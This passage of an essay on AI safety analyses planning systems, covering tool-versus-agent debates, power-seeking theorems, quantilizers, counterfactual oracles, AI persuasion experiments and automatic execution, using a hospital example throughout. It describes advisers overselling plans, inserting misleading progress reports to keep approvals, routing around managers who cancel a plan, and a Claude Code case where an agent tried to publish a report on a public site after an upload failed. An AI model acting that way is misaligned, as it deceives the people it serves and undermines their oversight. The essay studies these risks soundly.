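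Arnold's readers also disagreed about how much it matters if good plans are rare. One commenter noted that picking out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits and picking out one in ten billion takes about 33, and he didn't think this was a difference in kind. He proposed training a model to imitate people's judgements of plans and using it to guide the search. He later guessed that the real task would need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but still expected better methods to supply them. A critic objected that people might need ten hours to judge a single plan. At that rate, checking ten billion plans one at a time would take about 11 million years.

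The first commenter replied that people don't have to wait for a perfect plan, because they can say which of two bad plans is better. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. The critic was not persuaded that this would work for every problem, since seeing that a self-driving car has crashed is much easier than building one that never does.

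Comparing plans helps when people can see partial progress. Hospital managers could notice that one plan turns away fewer sick patients than another, and a search could use that comparison to find better plans. If neither plan looked harmful to them, their comparison would contain no information about the harm.

### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo responded to Arnold's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument can be worded the same way for each task, but its conclusion is false for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seizing resources. Ngo thought the conclusion was very likely false for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and probably false for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. That left founding a billion-dollar company,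 curing cancer, taking over the United States and solving the alignment problem. He asked what makes any of these different from chess.

One commenter replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated from the rest of the world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it. Founding a company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments. Another commenter suggested that the easiest way to a billion-dollar company might be to start a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation. That plan meets the target as stated, but a planner could find it only if its model included governments and currencies.

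A task can be isolated from the wider world for one planner but not for another. A chess program's model contains pieces and squares, so its plans contain only moves. One commenter imagined an oracle that knows about the wider world and looks for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It tells its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster concludes that the user knows about his affair, so he tries to lose gracefully. Ngo agreed that such a planner might win even more reliably than a chess program. But chess programs already play extremely well without planning this way, so he saw no reason to expect training for good play to produce such a planner.

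The chess case supports the earlier point about narrow models and fixed lists of actions, but we can't infer from it whether people can keep a cancer planner's model equally narrow. Some parts of the work may allow it. One of Arnold's readers thought a specialised system might cure cancer while working in an environment simple enough for people to state the goal completely. But a service that organised clinical trials would need a much wider model, because it would have to predict how patients, doctors and regulators behave.

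Ngo and Yudkowsky had ranked tasks in a similar order. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-checkable proof of a theorem were enough to save the world, he would make that the main line of research, because a system that only proved theorems might be much safer. He gave three reasons why science is more dangerous: people have to understand and judge the answers, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is itself a search for actions with particular effects. A system that only analysed data it had not influenced would fall between mathematics and active science.

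Ngo still wanted to know why danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. A commenter on Arnold's dialogue admitted that nobody knows where the threshold is, but he thought a company that must make money from a real product in a competitive industry was above it. A planner that can outwit competitors is already close to being able to outwit people in general.

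Ngo thought the order in which systems gain abilities matters most. Humans took over the world but have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them for gaining power and not for mathematics. Developers might instead build systems that are much better at science than at gaining power. At some level of ability such systems could also gain power, but by then they might already have done enough useful work.

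Yudkowsky had answered this by arguing that training an excellent driver of red cars also produces an excellent driver of blue ones, because the two tasks need the same skills. He thought that scientific research and taking over the world had more in common than Ngo realised, and noted that people whose brains evolved for life on the savannah also built nuclear power stations. Ngo replied that evolution had done little to improve human brains for science, so an AI trained for science might surpass people at it while remaining worse than them at gaining power. Both arguments rest on analogies. Settling the matter would require measuring how much ability at scientific research carries over to gaining power in systems trained the way planners are.

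Yudkowsky was also asking about plans for an unusually demanding task, stopping everyone in the world from building a dangerous AI. He used the destruction of all advanced computer chips as a stand-in for the scale of action required. A plan on that scale would probably be dangerous no matter who carried it out, but that doesn't imply that an excellent plan to shorten waiting times would be dangerous too.

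### Plans that stay on course

Soares, who moderated the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, argued that his point about steering past obstacles also applied to plans themselves. He imagined a plan for founding a company that would make the owner rich almost every time anyone followed it. Such a plan would have to include ways to adjust to whatever rivals did, so Soares found it frightening wherever it came from.

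Readers of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tested how far a plan could get without such corrections. They asked whether a superintelligent system could write a book that would let a beginner beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. One reader calculated that if each of the opponent's replies is 98 per cent predictable, the chance that a 40-move line goes as planned is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

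Real games are much less predictable. The same reader looked for the opening where players' choices were most predictable, and the chance of following it still fell to about 20 per cent after six moves. A beginner would therefore need either an enormous book or help during the game. This supports Soares's claim that a plan must adapt to work against a capable opponent.

Soares extended his argument to cases where people and an AI revise the plan together. People would want a plan that overcomes epidemics and budget cuts but lets them change its target or cancel it, and he thought planners would not include this exception by default.

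One reader questioned the assumption that the target stays fixed. A person who decides to clean the kitchen for five minutes pursues that goal single-mindedly, but someone looking for a new job may want a different kind of job by the time the search ends. He suggested that people do relatively little harm despite their considerable planning ability because their aims change in response to other people over time. He thought that a system given one fixed question might still be unsafe.

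A planning service receives a fixed goal with each request, so his reassurance doesn't apply to a plan that runs for years without review. The hospital could instead ask for monthly plans and reconsider the goal each time. This would lose some efficiency, because monthly plans are less likely to include investments that pay off after a year, but a mistaken goal would have less time to do damage.

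### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Wentworth did not prove that effective plans tend to gather resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved something related in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied a simplified world made of states, actions that lead from one state to another with known probabilities, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy collects the highest expected total of rewards, usually counting later rewards for less. Roughly, they defined the power of a state as

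power(state) = the average, over many possible goals, of the best result achievable from that state

Suppose a plan for the emergency department must begin by either closing it for good or keeping it open. If it stays open, the managers can later choose among three ways of running it. Each of the four final arrangements gets one of four different rewards, and nothing else affects how good a plan is. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, each representing a different goal. In 18 of them, the highest reward goes to an arrangement that needs the department open, so keeping it open is optimal for three-quarters of these goals.

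Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose relabelling states can turn the futures available after action B into part of the set available after action A. Then, among the rearrangements of any set of rewards, at least as many favour A as favour B. A switched-off agent typically has one future and a working agent has many, so for most goals, counted this way, an optimal agent avoids being switched off.

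The theorems describe optimal policies regardless of what kind of system finds or follows them, which fits Yudkowsky's advice to look at the work first. But the counting gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, and requesters don't choose their goals by shuffling rewards. A theorem about most goals also doesn't show whether a particular goal is an exception. If the managers ask only for the least possible waiting in the emergency department, for example, their goal belongs to the quarter that favours closing it.

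The theorems also assume a finite, fully described world. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many decision procedures that are not optimal, provided that changing the goal can redirect them in the right way. Their result removes the assumption of optimality but still relies on counting goals. "Power" here means having good results within reach for many goals. A driver who stays on a road with three exits has more power in this sense than one who takes the first exit, though neither has taken anything from anyone.

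The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenged the wider thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asked whether rationality alone would make some kinds of choice more likely than others. He found three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to keep more choices available for later. He found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. He concluded that these tendencies at most weakly support the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

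Gallow and Turner agree that random goals favour keeping options open. This is a weaker claim than Wentworth's, which is that most effective plans gather resources at other people's expense. His conclusion also depends on facts about the world, such as that other people hold the resources a plan needs and that taking them is cheaper than buying them. Courts and police exist partly to stop taking from being the cheaper option. They succeed fairly well with hospitals that need beds, but might not with a planner that could find unforeseen ways round them.

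### Searches that stop short of the best plan

If the danger comes from searching too hard, a planner could search less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans that experienced hospital managers would write. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of those at random. When q is 1, it imitates the managers. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to choosing the highest-scoring plan they could have written.

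The method can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was before:

P(plan, after selection) ≤ P(plan, trusted distribution) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each plan would do, and adding up over all plans, gives

expected harm after selection ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution ÷ q

If one in 10,000 managers' plans would cause a disaster and q is 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 per cent. This bound holds even if the scores are badly wrong, and nobody has to define harm in advance, as long as no plan counts as having negative harm. Searching for the single highest-scoring plan offers no such guarantee, because that plan might be the disastrous one.

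The protection comes from the trusted distribution, as the earlier example with a million plans shows. Suppose the quantilizer starts with all million plans equally likely, and only the 95 harmful successes do any damage. To keep just the 100 successful plans, q has to be 0.0001. The bound then allows the chance of harm to rise by a factor of 10,000, from 95 in a million to 95 per cent. It does rise that far, because 95 of the 100 remaining plans are harmful, so the quantilizer is no safer than the original search for success.

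Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already sometimes do well. If one manager in a hundred would write a plan that brought waits down to 120 minutes, selecting from the top 1 per cent of managers' plans could find it at a known risk. Selecting among researchers' plans won't produce a cure for cancer if no researcher would ever write a plan that achieved one. A planner could enlarge the distribution to include stranger ideas, but people would have less reason to trust the enlarged distribution.

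The bound also applies to a single draw of a whole plan. If a service instead made ten daily decisions separately, each with q at 10 per cent, a particular sequence of ten decisions could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The rule would then give almost no protection against a harm that needed all ten steps.

### What people can catch before they follow a plan

Even if many effective plans are harmful, people can still refuse to carry them out. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah agreed that powerful plans require reasoning about consequences and that this is a major source of danger. But he argued that a system which only states its plans would have to be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe than one that acts on them itself, because its plans would need to be complicated enough that the people following them did not realise where they led. He thought there was a reasonable chance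 that limiting systems to stating plans, along with similar precautions, would keep people safe until AI could help them deal with the wider danger.

Yudkowsky did not think that having an AI output plans instead of actions was a significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough for people to save the world with them. If the plans were too weak to do much harm, he thought the system would be almost useless for that purpose. His example was instructions for building microscopic machines, which might run to megabytes and direct the placement of trillions of atoms. No person could check what all of those instructions were for.

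Shah's point applies well to plans that people can follow in outline. A manager can read the proposal to discourage patients by text message and ask what will happen to those who stay at home. Yudkowsky's example involves plans whose effects nobody could work out by reading them. Many useful plans probably lie in between, with steps that are easy to understand separately but hard to assess together.

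Drexler accepts that separating advice from action doesn't solve this problem. Even a service that gains nothing by pushing its client towards one option could offer options that meet the stated objective in a perverse way. He says that avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

To improve the assessment, Drexler would use AI models that predict what people would disapprove of and drop options with serious side effects. Other systems would look for ways each proposal could fail and report them to users and regulators, and monitors would watch for unexpected effects after people adopted a plan. All of these checks need the right information. If the hospital's assessment covers only patients who reach the emergency department, the text-message plan will look cheap, quick and successful.

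## How a plan affects the world through the person who reads it

The service that proposes texting patients to discourage them from coming in will often also write the report managers use to assess that plan. The report might open with the shorter wait and mention on page nine that some patients with early signs of a stroke may stay at home, or it might open with the stroke risk. Even if every sentence in both versions were true, the managers could approve the plan after reading the first and reject it after reading the second.

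Delivering a plan is an action with its own effects. The service can't avoid this by reporting every consequence of the plan, because the list would never end, so something has to determine what the report includes and stresses.

Karnofsky's tool affects the world through its reader when it summarises its calculation "in a user-friendly manner", as he put it in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He saw no reason to expect trickery at that step.

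### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky identified four unexplained steps in Karnofsky's sketch of a Google Maps AGI: how the program works out what the user wants, models the world, searches when it can't try every action, and explains the result. The sketch covers the explanation in a single line of code, which tells the program to report the leading action.

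That line is easy to fill in for a route, but not for every plan. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, advises a player to move a pawn and the player asks why, the real answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. A planner that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer relies on a prediction of how a protein will fold, which people can't check for themselves. Yudkowsky expects that after a dozen answers like this, the designers would require plans to be understandable.

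The new requirement means the program now has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The possible failures depend on how the designers score explanations. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die and nothing can prevent it. He kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers score the outcome instead of the accuracy of the user's beliefs, the program might tell a useful lie. If they score the user's happiness, it might persuade the user to take drugs.

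Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain. He argued that "Just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that the mathematics behind it could go wrong in much the same ways as an agent's. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* takes a similar position, that there may be some difference in safety but a tool's mathematics isn't much easier to get right. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not made much progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human has to approve a plan.

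### A fixed procedure for printing plans

Karnofsky answered in the comments below Yudkowsky's reply. He made his proposal precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. His program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about the policy's effects. Fixed algorithms without a utility function would do the printing and answering, and no part of the program would carry out the policy. Developers would examine the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, then use other tools to put it into practice.

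This design would prevent the system in the disease example from deliberately choosing words to drive the reader to suicide, because a fixed printing procedure doesn't compare sentences by their effect on him.

Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's reasoning can't be printed in a form people can read. AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining every program that could have produced that input, and nobody knows what those programs represent. The objection weakened Karnofsky's argument only a little, because he had chosen AIXI for its precision and did not consider it a promising design.

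Yudkowsky's other objection applies to any planner. Someone who asks about a plan's effects wants to know the ones that matter to them. Suppose a plan frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program that lacks the information that people value music may not mention this. The designers could make it report all changes to files, but then it would need a rule for whether to include the constant changes to its own files. Even a fixed printing procedure therefore depends on knowledge of what its readers care about.

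This shows that a good summary is hard to write, but not that the program has to choose its words for their effect. The hospital's managers could write a fixed list of headings, such as waiting times, deaths, cost, staff turnover and patients who leave without treatment, and the program could fill in a prediction under each. The list would miss harms that nobody had thought of, as the delivery planner's narrow model does, but the program would have no tendency to hide them.

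Karnofsky thought ordinary software had already solved much of the problem. Users couldn't follow the internal calculations of Google Maps, but the map showed them what it predicted and roughly why. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its designers had good interfaces for this purpose, but neither man had checked. Yudkowsky guessed that keeping parts of his own future AI understandable to its programmers might account for 30 per cent of the total difficulty.

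Large language models have since made it easy to get a fluent explanation of almost any plan. But developers train these models partly on what people approve of, so their explanations, unlike the output of Karnofsky's fixed procedure, come from a process that has already selected words for their effect on readers.

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had criticised only an extraordinarily powerful kind of tool, and that Google Maps proved tools need not manipulate anyone. That is true of route finders, but Karnofsky had proposed the tool as a design for AGI. Another reader suggested that the program could replace the user in its model with a similar person who always follows its recommendations, work out what that person should do, and report this to the real user. The program would then not need to predict the real user's reaction, and tricking the modelled person would gain it nothing because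 that person obeys anyway.

### Advice scored as if the reader accepts it

Drexler develops essentially the same idea, without claiming that it is new. He distinguishes advice optimized to produce a result from advice optimized to produce a result if the client accepts it. Let U be the benefit to the client, and count it as zero if the client refuses the plan. An adviser optimized for results then maximizes

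P(accept) × E[U | carried out]

Here P(accept) is the probability that the client accepts the plan, and E[U | carried out] is the average benefit if the client carries it out. The adviser can raise its score with a better plan or a more persuasive report. Drexler expects such an adviser, at a minimum, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients adopt the plan that scores best.

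Conditional optimization removes the first factor and maximizes only

E[U | carried out]

Suppose the hospital can't reach its target of 120 minutes, but the service has found two plans that would partly achieve it. Plan A adjusts the nurses' shifts. It would save 60 minutes, and the managers would accept it with probability 0.9. Plan B reorganises the whole department. It would save 100 minutes, but the disruption would put many managers off, so the probability of acceptance is only 0.4. If the report understated the disruption, that probability would rise to 0.9.

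| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Minutes saved if carried out | Score for results | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described accurately | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Plan B, described accurately | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Plan B, oversold | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

An adviser optimized for results would recommend plan A if it had to describe both plans accurately. If it could choose its wording freely, it would oversell plan B. Overselling would be worthwhile once it raised plan B's chance of acceptance above 0.54. An adviser that used the conditional score would recommend plan B and gain nothing by overselling it.

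Overselling plan B also would not lower the planner's score, because the accurate and oversold descriptions have the same conditional score. Something else must determine which one the managers receive, perhaps a habit of optimistic language picked up in training. Drexler's argument removes one reason to manipulate the client, but designers still need a separate standard of accuracy for the report, which brings back Yudkowsky's question of what a good explanation is.

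A drawback of conditional optimization is that the adviser recommends plan B even though the managers will probably refuse it. An accurate report on plan B saves 40 minutes on average, while an accurate report on plan A would have saved 54.

### Menus of options

The managers could avoid this cost by asking for both plans. Suppose everyone who would accept plan B prefers it to plan A, and everyone who would accept plan B would also accept plan A. The managers then choose B with probability 0.4, A with probability 0.5 and neither with probability 0.1. The expected saving is

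0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 minutes

This is better than an accurate report on either plan alone, and the service doesn't have to persuade anybody.

Drexler also recommends offering menus of options, because people's preferences are often unclear. He argues that if the adviser is also optimized conditionally, its assessment of each option will be limited by its competence but not distorted by an aim to steer the client's choice.

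The Pareto criterion gives some extra protection here. Shops sometimes display an overpriced product to make the one beside it look like a bargain. An adviser could do the same by adding a plan slightly slower and more expensive than its favourite, but the Pareto criterion would remove that plan from the menu.

A menu can still influence the choice through what it leaves out. If 40 plans survive the Pareto test and the managers want to see three, the service can offer any of 9,880 menus while describing every plan accurately. People who see a cheap plan, an expensive plan and one in between may choose the middle one mainly because of its position. The managers could limit this influence by fixing a rule in advance. They might ask for the cheapest plan, the fastest plan and the one closest to halfway between them in cost, and keep the right to look at the other 37.

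### Where conditional optimization breaks down

The argument assumes that the report affects whether the managers accept a plan but not what happens afterwards. Real reports do both. If an accurate account of plan B's disruption makes the nurses pessimistic, they may carry it out half-heartedly and save only 80 minutes. A cheerful account that hides the disruption might save the full 100. The benefit then depends on the wording:

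E[U | carried out, wording]

The adviser now has an incentive to mislead, even though it isn't rewarded for getting its plan accepted. Designers could remove this incentive by scoring every plan as if the same imaginary staff carried it out with the same skill and enthusiasm, whatever the report said. But the adviser would then have no incentive to give clear instructions, which also affect how well people carry out a plan, so the designers would have to reward clarity separately.

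Acceptance can also be evidence about the client's circumstances. Consider a plan C that saves 100 minutes in hospitals with spare nurses and 20 minutes elsewhere. A quarter of hospitals have spare nurses, so the average saving if every hospital used the plan would be

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 minutes

Suppose only managers with spare nurses would accept plan C, and the service doesn't know which kind of hospital it is advising. Hospitals that accept plan C save an average of 100 minutes. A service that scores each plan only by its results in hospitals that accept it will therefore rank C above plan A, which saves 60 minutes everywhere. The service could also raise a plan's score by wording the report so that only managers in favourable circumstances accept. Sometimes this wording would be a useful warning, such as "do not try this without spare nurses", but it could also frighten away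 hospitals that the plan would have helped a little.

The solution is to calculate what the plan would cause if somebody imposed it on the hospital described in the request. In the notation of causal inference, the score becomes

E[U | do(plan), situation]

The "do" means the plan is set from outside, so the managers' willingness to accept it provides no information about their hospital. Drexler's argument holds for this quantity as long as the plan's wording doesn't affect how the staff carry it out.

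Neither version of the score prevents manipulation that is part of the plan. The calculation takes the managers' acceptance as given, but the plan still acts on nurses, patients and trade unions. If misleading the nurses' union would get a new rota approved sooner, a plan that includes this step will score higher.

The managers can become targets too, once they have accepted. Suppose a one-year plan needs their approval every month, and the service takes only the first approval as given. If each of the other eleven has a 0.9 chance, the plan will survive the whole year with a probability of

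0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

If the plan includes misleading progress reports that raise the chance of each approval to 0.99, the probability of getting all twelve rises to about 0.9. The service then has a strong reason to include those reports. Designers could have the service treat all twelve approvals as given, but they would have to identify in advance every point at which the managers might change their minds.

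The last difficulty is that a developer might score individual plans conditional on acceptance and still decide which version of the adviser to sell by how many clients renew. If clients prefer advisers whose plans sound appealing, P(accept) again affects which adviser the developer chooses. Drexler accepts this and expects that, unless something counteracts it, competition will favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices. He thinks the main concern will be people who use AI to deceive on a large scale for profit and power.

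### Answers that make themselves true

A service can influence its readers even if it only makes predictions. Suppose the hospital asks the service how many nurses will resign this year and publishes the answer. If the forecast is 5 per cent, the nurses stay calm and 5 per cent resign. If it is 30 per cent, many decide to leave before their wards become short of staff, and 30 per cent resign. Either forecast would prove accurate if published, so scoring the service only on accuracy does not favour the less harmful one.

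*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists related ways an oracle's answers could improve its score without helping anyone. The answers might lead users to ask easy, useless questions, or make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict.

Whether a real forecasting service would do this depends on how it works. A program that calculates the most likely future and prints it never compares the effects of different answers. Its designers would have to add that comparison, and if the program already predicted well, they might see no reason to. But a general predictor trained on the hospital's records would probably learn that published forecasts affect resignations, because the records would include past forecasts and their effects. The predictor wouldn't necessarily use this to choose forecasts for their effects, but it could if training rewarded doing so.

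A simple precaution is to ask what would happen if the service returned a blank page. Stuart Armstrong, who had criticised Karnofsky's distinction in 2012, later turned this idea into a scoring rule for what he called a counterfactual oracle. A random event occasionally hides the answer from everybody, and the oracle receives a score only in those cases:

score = the accuracy of the answer if nobody reads it, and 0 if somebody does

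The hospital might lock away one forecast in a hundred and score the oracle by comparing that forecast with the actual number of resignations at the end of the year. The managers would read the other 99, but those would not affect the score. Since the oracle can't predict which forecasts will stay hidden, it scores best by always forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A forecast of 30 per cent would then be a mistake if only 5 per cent of nurses would resign without hearing it.

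This works if the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that maximized its total score over many questions could use the answers people read today to make next year's hidden answers easier to get right.

The method is much less useful for plans. If nobody reads a plan, nobody carries it out, so the hidden cases provide no evidence of whether it would have worked. The managers could instead ask the service to predict something they can check, such as the plan their own staff would write after six months of work if the service returned nothing. In the hidden cases, the staff would write that plan, and the hospital could compare it with the prediction. The managers would get a good plan six months early, but probably not a better one than people could write.

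A closer equivalent for plans would be a lottery, in which the hospital picks some plans at random, carries them out whatever its managers think of them, and scores the service only on those. Persuading the managers would then not raise the service's score. But the hospital would sometimes have to follow a plan its managers had rejected, which few hospitals could accept for anything important.

### How far AI advice moves people

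This matters largely because AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that they are very good at it, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

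| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong incentives and were well prepared. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the researchers allowed for chance, no human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

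The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

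Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and inaccurate ones were just as likely to leave people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on readers to notice when an adviser oversells a plan. A one-year plan for a hospital could easily contain more than 37 factual claims, and managers who felt well informed after reading it might be mistaken.

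The experiments differ importantly from a planning service because the researchers told the AI to persuade. They therefore measured how well the models can persuade, not how often a model asked for a plan would try to. The comparison with the hospital is also rough, since a point on a scale of agreement isn't a percentage point in the chance of accepting a plan. Still, overselling plan B becomes worthwhile once it raises the chance of acceptance by 14 points, and the AI moved opinions by about 13 points in 15 minutes.

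Hospital managers should be harder to persuade than online participants, because they know the subject, can check claims against their own records and will have to live with the result. But the AI still outperformed human persuaders among participants who knew more about the issue, by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Managers' knowledge of hospitals also may not help them much in judging claims about an unfamiliar plan.

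The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months. This fading offers some protection when managers review a plan every few months, since they may see it more clearly by then, but not when they approve a plan in one meeting and can't reverse it.

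Flattery could make the problem worse. If the managers are proud of a new ward that causes most of the delays, a service might win their approval by planning around it and praising it. Wang and colleagues found an aversion to unwelcome truths in models, which could push a service the same way. The managers' ratings of the service would be a poor check. In the donation experiment, people found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and thought it had taught them more. A hospital that renewed its contract with the adviser its managers rated highest could end up choosing the one best at persuading them.

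The managers could reduce the pressure by asking for a short report with a limited number of claims and having someone other than the service check the source for each one. They could also wait a few days before deciding. The experiment with shorter, slower messages gives some reason to think a length limit would help, but even then the AI was about as persuasive as the average coached debater. None of these measures helps managers who approve plans without reading them.

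## What changes when a plan is carried out automatically

Suppose the hospital's managers approve a 20-step plan from the planning service. Step 7 moves two nurses from the children's ward to the emergency department's evening shift, because the ward is usually quiet. The week step 7 is due, a virus outbreak fills the ward with patients.

What happens next depends on who or what carries out the plan. The managers could give it to an experienced head nurse who uses her judgement, or to a clerk with orders to follow it exactly. They could turn it into a script that changes the rota software on fixed dates. At the extreme, they could use an automatic executor, a program that sends each result to the planning service, requests the next step and performs it, with no person involved. This is the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky.

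| Executor | Who notices the full ward | Who can stop step 7 | Is the whole an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurse | She does | She or the managers | Yes |
| Clerk | He may, but his orders don't change | He can refuse, or the managers can step in | No |
| Script | Nobody, unless a programmer added a check | The managers, if they hear in time | No |
| Automatic executor | The planner, if its data cover that ward | Anyone able to disconnect the program | Yes |

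The head nurse with her plan and the automatic executor with its planner both meet the definition of an agent, but they correct course differently. The head nurse treats the waiting-time target as one concern among many, so she leaves the two nurses where they are and looks for help elsewhere. The automatic executor corrects course only towards the goal in the request. If that goal is only a shorter emergency wait, the planner could recommend the transfer even when it has data showing that the children's ward is full.

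Neither the clerk nor the script adjusts the plan along the way. But the clerk would probably refuse if a step told him to lock the ambulance entrance, whereas a script that controlled the doors would lock it.

With an automatic executor, the goal also persists between requests. Even if developers clear the planner's memory after every answer, the executor sends the goal and a log of past results back with the next question. The whole system can therefore pursue the 120-minute target for a year even if the planner has no preferences of its own. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of coding tools, defines an agent similarly, as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

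### Open-loop and closed-loop execution

The clerk and the script use open-loop execution, carrying out a fixed sequence of steps without adjusting it to what happens. The head nurse and the automatic executor use closed-loop execution, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones.

Small failures add up quickly in open-loop execution. If each of the 20 steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that they all work is

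0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the executor can notice a failure and try each step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance that the whole plan works is

0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

With 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.6 per cent without retries and 78 per cent with them. Retries help only if the executor detects the failures. If it detected only half of them, it would complete the 20-step plan about 59 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is true of a bounced email but not of a wrong drug dose.

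Feedback matters less when the results of each step are predictable. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, models that wrote a complete plan did better than models that chose one action at a time, but each action in those tests had a fixed effect, which made the results much more predictable than they would be in a hospital.

Retries don't help much against people who oppose a plan. If the nurses' union blocks a new rota once, it will probably block the same rota again. The executor needs another route, such as hiring agency staff. If opponents block half of the possible routes, a plan with one route succeeds half the time, but an executor that can try four independent routes succeeds about 94 per cent of the time.

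Open-loop execution therefore makes a plan both less useful and less able to overcome resistance. Blocking one essential step is enough to stop a fixed plan. With closed-loop execution, the same ability to adapt that helps the hospital cope with a flu outbreak could also help the executor get around a manager who tries to cancel the plan, unless the goal or the list of permitted actions rules this out. But a fixed plan can still do serious harm in a single step, such as running a script that deletes every patient's records.

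Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a small case from inside the company involving Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write and run software. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but a separate safety check blocked the attempt. A fixed script with no alternative route would not have tried to publish the report there.

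### The critics of fixed plans

AI researchers were arguing about the limits of fixed plans in the 1980s. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, criticised an idea he traced to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. The book compared a plan to a computer program and explained organised behaviour as the execution of such plans. Agre objected that this leaves execution to a "dumb executive" that has little idea why it is doing what it does.

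Agre argued that people mostly improvise. They continually redecide what to do, and a plan is only one of the things they may consult. This need not take much computation, because the reasons for acting rarely change much from one moment to the next, and a program can store its reasoning and update only the parts that have changed. Agre demonstrated this with a program that acted in a simple simulated world. His collaborator David Chapman wrote another, called Pengi, which played a video game by continually working out its best course of action.

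If Agre was right, a planning service supplies only part of the intelligence that a project needs, and the executor supplies the rest. The managers could help the executor by asking the service to give a reason for each step. If step 7 came with the reason "because the children's ward is quiet", a clerk would know to question it when the ward was no longer quiet.

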